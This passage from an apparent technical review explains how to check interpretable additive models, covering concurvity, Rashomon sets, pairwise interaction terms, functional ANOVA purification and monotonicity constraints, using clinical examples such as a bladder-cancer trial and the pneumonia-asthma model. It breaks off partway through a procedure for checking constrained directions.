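They repeated this test on six datasets with outcomes simulated from five different additive models. Algorithms tended to recover curves best when the same algorithm had generated them. In their worst cases, the fused lasso and one of the tree methods came closest to the true curves, and the explainable boosting machine and splines did less well. Splines also had the largest gap between their rankings for accuracy and for recovering the curves. A hospital doesn't know whether its true curves are smooth or jagged, so it has little reason to settle on one algorithm in advance.

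### Where the curves agree

Different fitting methods can still produce the same curves. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to 20,433 districts in the California Housing data in four ways: separate neural networks, backfitting, a single shared network, and boosted trees. The curves for median income coincided over the whole range. Those for house age, latitude and longitude coincided wherever there were many districts, including at several unexpected peaks and dips. The curves differed mainly in the tails, where there were few districts.

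Di Cecco takes this as evidence that the data largely determine the curves, except when inputs are strongly correlated, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms. For those inputs, the data determine the sum of the two curves but not each curve separately, and the four routes may agree only because they are all biased toward smooth curves. This reading seems right. Disagreement shows that more than one curve fits the data, but agreement is weaker evidence that only one does, especially when the algorithms are similar.

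### Penalising curves that overlap

Siems and colleagues proposed to remove concurvity during training. They add a penalty to the loss, equal to a weight λ times the average correlation between pairs of curves:

$$R_\perp=\frac{2}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

If every pair of curves has zero correlation, no curve can be a combination of the others, so concurvity as defined above is impossible.

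On California Housing, they trained neural additive models from 60 random starting points, with and without the penalty. Without it, the importance of correlated inputs varied widely between starts, and the curves for population and number of households were both large but mostly cancelled each other out. With the penalty, both curves became small and importances varied less, while the curve for median income stayed the same. The typical prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64, so the penalised model does not compute the same function as the original.

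A steadier curve is not necessarily more accurate. When Siems and colleagues tested two inputs that were exact copies of each other, the penalised model used one or the other depending on the random start. When the correlation was 0.9, it picked the input that produced the outcome more often, though not always. For latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, because the penalty pushes the model to rely on one input of a correlated pair. A hospital that trained a single penalised model would get a clean plot with no sign that another random start would have led the model to use the other input.

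Zhang and colleagues objected that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. Their counterexample is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)-0.1x_1-0.1x_2$$

with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. When *x*₁ is the smaller of the two, raising it by a small amount raises *f* by 0.9 times that amount. When it is the larger, raising it lowers *f* by 0.1 times that amount. As Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty, the fitted curves became less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way, and it remained hard to say what either input contributed.

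The example is a somewhat unfair test of the penalty, because no additive model can represent this function. But the same thing happened in one of Siems and colleagues' tests, which used a variable and its absolute value. The penalty cut the correlation between the two curves from 0.92 to −0.03, but one curve ended up as roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising nonlinear dependence too, though the penalty would still only choose one of many sets of curves that fit.

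### Reporting the whole set of good models

Another response is to describe all the good models together. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing such a set is generally infeasible. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a good approximation for additive models with step-shaped curves. They treat the heights of all the steps as one point in a high-dimensional space and find an ellipsoid in which almost every point is a model that fits well.

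A researcher can then find the smallest and largest importance that any model in the ellipsoid gives an input. When the task was to predict diabetes in data on 768 women, glucose remained important even in the model that relied on it least. Zhong and colleagues could therefore say that glucose was important in all the models within 1% of the best loss, which is a much stronger claim than a tall curve from one model can support.

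Zhong and colleagues also returned to the intensive-care records and sampled 10,000 models. The risk dropped near 330 in 7,012 of them and jumped upwards in some of the others. They suggest this is because the step covers only about 0.012% of the patients, or roughly three people. That is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' explanation, since a value filled in for many patients should produce a step that contains many patients. The two teams may have divided the range or handled missing values differently. Anyone with the data could check by counting the patients with a value of exactly 332.

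The 1% margin is a choice, and the set leaves out splines and other smooth curves. Many different sets of steps are possible, and Zhong and colleagues admit that people may struggle to understand them all. Zhang and colleagues still think the best available compromise is to give experts several models, because the experts may know which input makes causal sense.

People who want only a ranking of the inputs face the same problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning without ties. If one good model relies more on saturation and another more on pressure, a ranking faithful to both must change between them. Keeping it the same would mean being wrong about one model or declaring a tie. In boosted trees, the order can depend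 on which input the algorithm happens to use first. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) attributes this to each tree correcting the errors of earlier ones, which lets that input keep its lead.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances from at least 25 refitted models and reporting ties. Curves are also easy to average, since the average of several additive models is itself additive. But *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) advises first checking whether the explanations cluster around a single one. If half the models rely on latitude and half on longitude, the average relies on both equally and describes none of the models.

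### A procedure for checking the curves

A hospital that wants to rely on an additive model's curves can check them in five steps.

1. Fit the model with at least one smooth method and one that allows jumps, each with ten or more random seeds and resampled training sets. Keep the models whose loss on unused patients is close to the best, and decide beforehand what counts as close.
2. Centre all the curves on the same patients. Plot every version of each curve together, above a histogram showing how many patients have each value.
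3. Where the curves separate, look at the histogram. If there are few patients, report that the data do not determine the curve in that range. If there are many, look for other inputs whose curves change in the opposite direction, which is a sign of concurvity. For such a group, report the sum of the curves over combinations of values that patients actually have, because the data determine the sum much better than its parts.
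4. When only some methods show a jump, inspect the records at that value for filled-in numbers or treatment thresholds. Then simulate outcomes from a smooth curve, as Chang and colleagues did, and see whether the jump appears anyway.
5. Publish the chosen model's curves together with the range of the alternatives. State separately which conclusions hold in every model, such as the importance of glucose, and which depend on the method or the seed.

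The check takes little time, as additive models for tabular data are usually quick to fit. Its main limitation is that it compares only additive models. If low oxygen is more dangerous for older patients than for younger ones, every model will miss that interaction, and their curves may still agree perfectly.

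## Checking an additive model for effects that depend on two inputs at once

Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but always cause internal bleeding in patients who take both. Half of a hospital's patients take the first drug and half take the second, independently. If *x*₁ is 1 for patients who take the first drug and 0 for the rest, and *x*₂ is defined the same way for the second drug, then the outcome is *y* = *x*₁*x*₂, where 1 means bleeding and 0 means none. This is an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of the other.

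An additive model that predicts the probability directly, without a link function, can only approximate this with *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. For independent inputs, the slope with the smallest squared error is

$$w_1=\frac{\text{Cov}(x_1,y)}{\text{Var}(x_1)}=\frac{\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14}{\tfrac14}=0.5$$

The other drug has the same slope. The baseline *b* is −0.25, which makes the average prediction equal the average outcome of 0.25.

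| Drugs taken | Share of patients | True outcome | Additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| First only | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second only | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 25% | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the outcome is 0.1875, so the model explains two thirds of the variance. Each drug adds nothing to the risk for patients who don't take the other one and adds 1 for patients who do, but a doctor reading the model would conclude that each drug adds 0.5, which is wrong for every patient. The explanation is still causally faithful to the model, since changing *x*₁ changes the model's output by exactly 0.5. But the model doesn't match the phenomenon, and refitting it would not reveal the mismatch, because every good additive fit has these slopes.

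### Adding terms for pairs

The obvious repair is to let the model use some pairs of inputs together. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, called the result a GA²M:

$$g(E[y])=\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

People can still read each pair term as a heat map, with one input along each axis. But 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, too many to inspect. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that models with a neural network for every pair could not run on more than about 100 inputs. Their own models learn during training which pairs to use, up to a number the designer sets.

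To choose the pairs, Lou and colleagues first fit the single-input curves and freeze them. Then, for each pair, their method FAST cuts each input's range once, giving four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each quadrant. It tries all the cuts and ranks the pair by how much of the error the best ones remove. In the drug example, the four quadrants are the four rows of the table, so this step would remove all the error. Finally, they fit full pair terms for the top-ranked pairs.

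On ten datasets, adding pair terms cut the additive model's error by an average of 16% for numerical outcomes and 19% for yes-or-no outcomes. Random forests, black boxes that average many trees, cut it by 17% and 21%. The gains from pair terms varied widely. The error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a physics task.

The ranking can miss weak interactions and include false ones. In a simulation with eleven true pairs and 10,000 records, FAST put ten of them at the top but ranked a false pair above the eleventh. It can also rank a pair highly because one of its inputs correlates with an input from a true pair. Lou and colleagues found that the weight of such a pair shrank once they fitted it alongside the true one.

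### Dividing an effect between single inputs and the pair

With a pair term, the model can fit the drug data perfectly, but there are again many ways to write it down without changing a prediction. Here are three:

| | Baseline | Each drug's own term | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 if the patient takes both |
| B | 0 | 1 if taken | −1 if the patient takes at least one |
| C | 0.25 | +0.25 if taken, −0.25 if not | +0.25 if the patient takes both or neither, −0.25 otherwise |

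A doctor who looked only at the single-input terms would conclude from A that neither drug has any effect, and from B that each drug is sure to cause a bleed.

Statisticians settle the matter with a convention called the functional ANOVA, which picks version C. It gives single inputs as much of the effect as they can carry and leaves the pair only what remains. For independent inputs the terms are

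$$f_1(x_1)=E[y\mid x_1]-E[y],\qquad f_{12}=y-E[y]-f_1-f_2$$

Because each single-input term averages zero, and so does every row and column of the pair's heat map, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the outcome. In the drug example, each of the three terms contributes 0.0625, so the additive model, which has only the two single-input terms, could explain exactly two thirds of the variance.

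*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple procedure for converting a fitted model to this form. In version A, the pair table has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), whose averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtracting these averages from the table and adding them to the first drug's term leaves the rows (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25, and moving them to the second drug's term leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). Moving the averages of the single-input terms into the baseline then gives version C. None of these steps changes a prediction. The procedure also handles terms with more than two inputs, starting with those that have the most. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses it on tree ensembles before plotting their terms.

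When Lengerich and colleagues fitted boosted trees to California house prices, the raw heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This oddity disappeared after the conversion.

The terms also depend on which patients the averages cover. In the drug example, the first drug's slope equals the share of patients who take the second. If that share fell from 50% to 10%, the slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, though the drugs would work as before. Lengerich and colleagues found that in intensive-care data, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed depending on how they weighted the patients. Anyone who publishes such a curve should therefore state which population it was averaged over.

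### When the inputs are correlated

When inputs are correlated, this convention can produce a pair term even if the effects simply add up. Suppose *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, where the inputs have a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Knowing *x*₁ also gives information about *x*₂, so the expected outcome given *x*₁ alone is 1.8*x*₁. Likewise, the expected outcome given *x*₂ alone is 1.8*x*₂. Adding the two counts the shared information twice, and the formula above corrects for this with a pair term of −0.8(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

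Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, call this redundancy and distinguish it from synergy, where two inputs together carry information that neither carries alone. They tell the two apart by the covariance between the pair term and the whole function, which is positive for synergy, as with the two drugs, and negative for redundancy, as in the sum above. An additive model can represent *x*₁ + *x*₂ perfectly, so a hospital that treated every non-zero pair term as synergy would add heat maps it did not need.

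One example of synergy is a bike-sharing dataset in which the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. An additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, a neural network 6.6%, and a model with a few low-order interactions 6.2%. An example of redundancy is predicting which trees cover a plot of land, where soil type and altitude carry overlapping information. The additive model was right 72.4% of the time, the neural network 80.4%, and the model with interactions 82.2%. Redundancy probably does not explain all of this second gap, because overlap alone does not prevent an additive model from fitting.

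### Credit for inputs that have no effect

A model that cannot express an effect may also borrow other inputs to imitate it. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, showed this with linear models, which are additive models whose curves must be straight lines. They took the real records of 14,407 people in an American health survey, with 79 inputs, and replaced the outcome with a simulated risk that depended only on age *a* and body mass index *b*:

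$$\text{log-odds}=1.265a+0.0233+(1-p)(0.388b-0.325)+p(1.714b^2-1)$$

As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the effect of body mass index changes from a straight line to a U-shape. Lundberg and colleagues made eleven datasets, with *p* rising in steps of 0.1, and fitted a linear logistic regression and boosted trees to each. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each model relied on the 77 irrelevant inputs. The linear model relied on them more and more as the curvature grew, while the trees used only age and body mass index at every value of *p*.

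The irrelevant inputs slightly improved the linear model's accuracy because some of them had curved relationships with age or body mass index, so a weighted sum of them could fit curvature that a straight line could not. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (Vowels, 2020) reports the same pattern with a single added irrelevant variable and warns that larger samples may only reinforce this kind of false conclusion.

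Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the trees can be more interpretable than the linear model, even when the two are equally accurate. That is true for someone who wants to learn about the causes of death in the simulation. But the linear model's coefficients correctly describe what it computes, since it does use the irrelevant inputs. The simulation also contains no interaction on the log-odds scale, so an additive model with flexible curves could have fitted it. An additive model that leaves out an interaction between two inputs could still rely on irrelevant inputs in the same way. If the hospital's records noted which patients had received a warning about combining the two drugs, the model might attribute the bleeding to the warning.

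### Comparing with an unrestricted model

To check for interactions, a hospital can fit an additive model and an unrestricted one, such as boosted trees, to the same patients and compare their errors on patients not used to fit either. If the unrestricted model does clearly better over several random splits, the hospital can add the top-ranked pairs to the additive model one at a time and record how much of the gap each one closes. A more direct test is to fit a model in which one pair cannot interact but all other interactions are allowed, and measure how much the error rises. Lou and colleagues found a method of this kind very accurate, but it took almost a week on 10,000 simulated records, whereas FAST took about ten seconds.

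A gap in accuracy does not prove that the inputs interact. *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* (Panton, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) describes five simulations in which deeper trees predicted better although the inputs did not interact. In one, the outcome was the number of heads in ten coin flips, plus noise. When training was too slow, trees that could combine up to three inputs had an average error of 0.85, compared with 1.09 for single-input trees. With faster training, the single-input trees did best, with an average error of 0.79. Missing inputs and hidden subgroups also produced gaps.

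The scale of the outcome can also create an interaction. In one of Panton and colleagues' examples, a small red gemstone costs $100, a large red one $300, a small blue one $200 and a large blue one $600. In dollars, the large blue gemstone costs $200 more than it would if the separate effects of size and color were simply added. On a logarithmic scale this interaction disappears, because blue always doubles the price and large always triples it. Even the drug interaction disappears on the log-odds scale. A score of −15 + 10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ gives a risk below 1% for patients who take one drug or neither, and above 99% for those who take both. A hospital should therefore tune both models properly and try another link function before it adds any pairs.

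A small gap doesn't prove additivity either. The unrestricted model may have had too little data to find the interaction. Panton and colleagues cite a standard result that an interaction half the size of a main effect takes 16 times the sample to estimate equally well. The interaction may also matter for only a few patients. If 90% of patients took each of the two drugs, the additive model would explain about 95% of the variance, but its largest error would be for the 1% who take neither. It would predict that starting either drug alone raises these patients' risk by 0.9, when the true increase is zero. The hospital should therefore compare errors within such groups as well as overall, especially where a doctor is likely to change an input.

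### Reporting a curve as an average

An additive model that fails this test can still be useful if its curves are labeled correctly. The slope of 0.5 correctly measures how much higher the share of patients who bleed would be across the whole hospital if everyone took the first drug than if nobody did, with use of the second drug unchanged. A manager comparing those two policies needs that number. Enouen and Liu similarly call additive explanations a useful approximation of first-order effects, even for bird photographs, where a model that added up separate image patches identified 33.2% of species correctly, compared with 65.0% for an unrestricted network.

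The label should identify the number as an average, name the population and, where possible, give the range. For the drug, the label would be "adds 0.5 on average where half of patients take the other drug, and between 0 and 1 for an individual". A doctor who read it would know to check the patient's other prescriptions.

### Which explanations are quick to compute

Keeping a model additive can also make some questions about its decisions easier to answer. For example, a patient classed as high-risk may ask which few facts were enough to settle the decision, which the plotted curves do not show directly. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how the time needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the model. In the table, "easy" means the time grows moderately, and "hard" means no known method is fast in every case and researchers believe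 none exists.

| Question | Each input has a short list of values | Continuous inputs, spline curves | Continuous inputs, neural or boosted-tree curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs whose change could reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the numerical score? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
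| What are the Shapley values of the yes-or-no decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Can this input ever change a decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The first two questions are easy whenever a program can quickly find the highest and lowest points of each curve. The program then ranks the inputs by how far each could move the score and goes through them in that order until the decision is certain or could change. But a neural network with one input can be so intricate that finding its highest point is hard. Shapley values are easy to compute for a score because each curve can be handled separately, but this doesn't work for a yes-or-no decision, which is no longer a sum of the curves.

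These are worst-case results, and a hospital can often avoid the hard cases. Sorting continuous inputs into a few bins, as many additive models already do, moves a model into the first column. Rounding that model's coefficients then also makes it feasible to compute the Shapley values of a decision. Bassan and colleagues leave models with pair terms to future work. The ranking method would need to change for those models, because how far one drug can move the score would depend on whether the patient takes the other.

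## Checking a prescribed direction against the data

In an ordinary additive model, the data decide where each curve rises and falls. A monotonicity constraint, such as the rule that more oxygen in the blood may never raise the predicted risk, takes part of that decision away from the data. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page in the manual of a popular program for fitting boosted trees, defines a rising constraint on an input *x* as

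$$f(x_1,\dots,x,\dots,x_n)\le f(x_1,\dots,x',\dots,x_n)\quad\text{whenever}\quad x\le x'$$

with all other inputs the same on both sides. A falling constraint reverses the inequality. The rule works for additive models too, but people often use it on boosted trees with many interactions, where the direction of a few inputs may be the only thing a reader can know without running the model.

### How boosted trees enforce a direction

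Each small tree splits patients into groups and adds the same number to the score of everyone in a group. Suppose the predicted risk is not allowed to fall with age, and the program evaluates a split between patients over 70 and the rest. If a higher number for the younger group would fit the data better, the program drops the split or gives both groups the same number.

Later questions divide these groups further, so the program also has to stop a subgroup of younger patients from getting a higher value than the older ones. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, describe how LightGBM, a rival program, did this at the time. If the first question gives the younger group 0.3 and the older group 0.6, the midpoint of 0.45 becomes the maximum for every later subgroup of younger patients and the minimum for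 every later subgroup of older ones.

This is stricter than the constraint requires. In their example, some points in the lower group have a true value of 0.7, and the matching points in the upper group have a value of 0.8. Predicting 0.7 for the lower points would therefore satisfy the constraint, but the ceiling holds the prediction at 0.45. A slower method that tracks the limits separately for each region predicts 0.7. In practice the difference may be small, because later trees can correct earlier ones. On census income data, the best method Auguste and colleagues tried lowered the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later.

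The constraint itself can change a curve much more. XGBoost's manual has a simulated example in which the effect of one input is 5*x* + sin(10π*x*), which rises overall but falls over about 45% of the range. The unconstrained model reproduces these waves, but the constrained model removes them. Someone who sees only the constrained curve cannot tell whether the data had dips, because the constraint would have removed them. A rise in the curve is better evidence, since the constraint would also have allowed a flat line.

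### A model that gave worse cancer a lower risk

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, a study of bladder cancer, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) show how far a rule and the data can differ. They used records from BOXIT, a 51-site British trial of patients whose cancer had not reached the bladder muscle. They excluded 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435 patients, 153 (35.2%) had a recurrence.

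They predicted recurrence from 18 inputs and constrained the direction of effect for seven of them, following European risk guidelines. For instance, a higher stage could never lower the predicted risk. They then fitted the same model without the constraints and compared the two over 50 folds, each time training on four fifths of the patients and testing on the rest.

The cohort's recurrence rates by stage ran opposite to the order in the guidelines. Stage Ta tumours stay in the bladder's inner lining, T1 tumours have grown into the tissue beneath it, and Tis is carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive cancer of the lining. The cancer came back in 45.1% of the 204 patients at Ta, 28.4% of the 183 at T1 and 18.8% of the 48 at Tis. If stage were the only input, the closest fit in which risk never falls from Ta to T1 to Tis would predict 35.2% for every patient.

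Abbas and colleagues looked for such conflicts inside a model by changing one input at a time to the next-worse value in the cohort, keeping the patient's other inputs fixed, and checking whether the predicted risk fell. The table gives the results for the unconstrained model.

| Input made worse | Share of tests in which the predicted risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
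| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Past recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 |

Some of these altered records may describe impossible patients. For example, raising the stage from T1 to Tis while the separate field for carcinoma in situ still reads "no" makes the record contradictory. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the large differences between inputs.

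The usual checks did not reveal the reversals. The AUC, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, was 0.718 without the constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference well within chance. Recalibrating the unconstrained model so that its predicted risks matched the observed rates did not remove the reversals. Plots of the ten most important inputs included neither stage nor carcinoma in situ. A simple logistic regression learned the same pattern, but anyone who read its coefficients would have seen it, because the coefficient for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 folds.

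With the constraints, the predicted risk never fell in the direction test, as the constraints guarantee. But stage, grade and carcinoma in situ still did not raise the risk meaningfully. Their median importance ranks were 17th, 15th and 18th out of 18. Abbas and colleagues write, "The constraint does not reorient these three features; it silences them." They attribute the model's recovered accuracy to the eleven unconstrained inputs. That explanation is probably incomplete, because four of the five most important inputs were constrained: past recurrence rate, age, and the number and diameter of the tumours.

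A doctor who learns that this model "respects" tumour stage could take that to mean any of three things.

| Statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| About the model: raising a patient's stage never lowers the predicted risk. | Yes. The constraint guarantees it. |
| About the cohort: patients at a higher stage had more recurrences. | No. They had far fewer. |
| About the disease: with the same treatment, a higher stage makes recurrence more likely. | The guidelines imply it, but neither version of the model is evidence for it. |

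The doctor could also make the opposite mistake and conclude from the nearly flat effect that stage has little to do with recurrence. In this cohort the two were strongly related.

### Whether the constraint was justified

Abbas and colleagues think that doctors probably treated the more advanced cancers more aggressively, and that the treatment prevented recurrences. A clinic that assigned treatment differently would not see the same pattern, so they consider a model with no stage effect safer than one with a reversed effect. They could not test this explanation because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity separate enough from severity. The pattern was just as clear among all 472 patients, so leaving out the 37 patients did not cause it. In PHOTO, another British trial, T1 patients also had fewer recurrences than Ta patients.

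Another possibility is that the prescribed direction is correct for progression and death but out of date for recurrence. The older risk tables come from before long-term BCG, an immune treatment for bladder cancer, was routine. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work on patients who received it, in whom past recurrences and the number of tumours predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death.

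Whether the constraint helps also depends on how a clinic uses the score. If the clinic treats patients as the trial did and uses the score only to schedule check-ups, the lower risk at T1 may be real, and flattening it loses information. The constraint is much easier to defend if the clinic uses the score to decide who gets intensive treatment, because a low score could lead the clinic to deny T1 patients the treatment that kept their risk low.

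Abbas and colleagues consider the result for the number of tumours decisive. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences, so the cohort was consistent with the guidelines on this input, yet adding tumours lowered the unconstrained model's prediction in 19.7% of tests. They conclude that the reversals can't be explained as the model correctly describing an unusual cohort. This is a good argument for constraining the number of tumours, but it doesn't apply to stage, where the cohort contradicts the rule.

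### Reversals that come from chance

The reversals for the number of tumours may be noise. Abbas and colleagues had 435 patients, but the sample-size criteria they applied required 1,454 for a model with 18 inputs.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, simulated how often noise makes a rising relationship appear to fall in the data. Their input was a count, such as a person's number of past offences, and the true outcome always rose with it, though more and more slowly. In each of 1,000 repetitions per setting, they drew 10,000 records, averaged the outcome at each count from 0 to 4, and checked whether the average ever fell as the count rose. It did in 0.7% to 29.8% of repetitions, depending on the setting. Falls were more common when the noise was larger, the true curve was flatter or high counts were rarer.

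Sampling noise can put two averages in the wrong order when one of them is based on few records. In one setting, the outcome was log(10 + *x*) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and only about 16 of the 10,000 records had a count of 4. The true average outcomes at counts of 3 and 4 differ by 0.074, and the standard error of the observed difference is about 0.053, so the observed averages should be in the wrong order about 8% of the time. Chen and Zhang ran this setting three times and got 7.9%, 8.3% and 10.4%.

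In such cases a constraint corrects a sampling error, and the constrained curve may be closer to the truth than the unconstrained one. But chance is unlikely to explain the stage pattern in the bladder trial. Even among patients without carcinoma in situ, the cancer returned in 47.4% of those at stage Ta and 28.3% of those at T1, and a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

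Chen and Zhang also want some directions enforced whatever the data show. They think a credit model should weigh a recent missed payment more heavily than an old one, even if the data suggest the opposite, because people deserve a chance to improve. A lender can reasonably adopt that rule, but the resulting curve reflects the lender's policy rather than a finding about borrowers.

### Whether lost accuracy reveals a wrong direction

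A drop in accuracy might reveal that a constraint has the wrong direction. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) tested constraints on five public credit datasets with three boosted-tree programs, tuning the constrained and unconstrained versions over the same settings. Constraints with directions chosen from economic reasoning lowered the AUC by between about zero and 2.9% of its unconstrained value. Koklev then reversed all the directions, using XGBoost only. The table shows the XGBoost results.

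| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | Cost with intended directions | Cost with reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

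Imposing the reversed directions lowered the AUC by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.9% for the intended ones. On the two largest datasets, the difference was large enough that the intended directions, taken together, almost certainly fit the data. On German Credit, neither reduction was distinguishable from zero, so we can't tell from the AUC which set of directions was right. The bladder trial was even smaller, so the fact that its constraints didn't reduce performance is not evidence that they agreed with the data, and for stage they plainly did not.

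The results on the Polish Bankruptcy dataset are harder to interpret. The intended directions reduced performance by more than half as much as the reversed ones did, and raised the average squared error of the predicted probabilities by about 13%. Koklev suggests that constraints in any direction would hurt performance substantially on this dataset, because so many inputs are constrained and there are few records. But the results would look the same if some of the 41 directions were wrong. Reversing them all at once cannot separate these explanations, though adding the constraints one at a time might.

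### Seeing a pattern before removing it

The best-known example of a reversed direction is the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk. Its builders found the problem because they had not constrained the curve. The example began with a mid-1990s project to send low-risk pneumonia patients home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks, but that a less accurate system had learned the asthma pattern as a readable rule. The pattern arose because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care.

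The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew to look for, perhaps about pregnant women. The team chose logistic regression because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pair terms to data from 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which made the researchers suspect that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. If they had required in advance that asthma never lower the predicted risk, its fitted effect would probably have been zero. The model would have looked sensible, and they would have had less reason to question the other two effects.

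Because the terms are separate, people can also change a curve after seeing it. Caruana and colleagues proposed setting the asthma effect to zero or redrawing it as positive. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for such edits and used it with a physician on the same pneumonia data. They removed the asthma effect and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, whom the model had treated like people 30 years younger. The second edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but the tool showed that the patients affected were disproportionately women.

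Editing also has risks. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool warned, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." To address this, Wang and colleagues record every edit with a written reason, so that an auditor can compare the curves before and after. A constraint imposed during training doesn't allow this comparison unless someone also fits the unconstrained model.

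Editing or constraining the model cannot establish how dangerous asthma would be without the extra care. Setting asthma's effect to zero is a compromise between the value the data support and a positive value that nobody has measured. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest treating the problem as a missing input instead. If the records showed whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, a refitted model would likely attribute the benefit to the specialist and show that asthma raises the risk. This is the best remedy when the information exists, but it requires data on enough asthma patients who did not get the special care.

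### Constraints that other inputs undo

A constraint applies to one input, but the information in that input may also reach the model through another. In *Monotone models*, a discussion that Garve opened with the developers of the explainable boosting machine, Caruana described a dataset that contains the same input twice without anyone noticing. The builder constrains one copy to rise. If the data call for a fall, the model can use the other copy to produce it, for example with

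$$f_1(x)+f_2(x)=x+(-2x)=-x$$

The first curve satisfies the rule, but every real patient's risk still falls. This is another example of concurvity, which also weakens the evidence from a rising curve because another input may be cancelling the rise. Caruana added that the problem affects all learning methods but is easier to see in a readable one.

For this reason, InterpretML's manual page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* recommends fitting the model freely and making the curve monotone afterwards. The software does this with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. It adjusts only the single-input curve, so the model can still violate the prescribed direction for an input that also appears in a pair term.

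Some users in the discussion preferred constraints during training. One worked in a regulated industry and needed every input to have a fixed direction, because a lender cannot sensibly tell an applicant that their debt is both too high and too low. Caruana agreed that training with constraints is the best method when they cover every input. Otherwise, the developers advised using constraints during training only for investigation, or when the builder is certain that the underlying relationship is monotone, as in some physical systems.

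Abbas and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by leaving out combined scores that repeat stage or carcinoma in situ. Their direction test could not show whether this was enough, because it holds all other inputs fixed and a constrained model passes it automatically. A simple additional check would be to average the constrained model's predictions over the real patients at each stage. If the averages still fall from Ta to Tis, other inputs account for at least part of the pattern.

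### A procedure for checking the direction

A hospital that wants to constrain a model can check each direction against its own data as follows.

1. Before fitting anything, write down the direction for each input and the reason for it, such as a guideline, a law of physics or a policy. Leave inputs unconstrained when the direction is in doubt. Koklev gives age as an example in credit, since its effect is often U-shaped.
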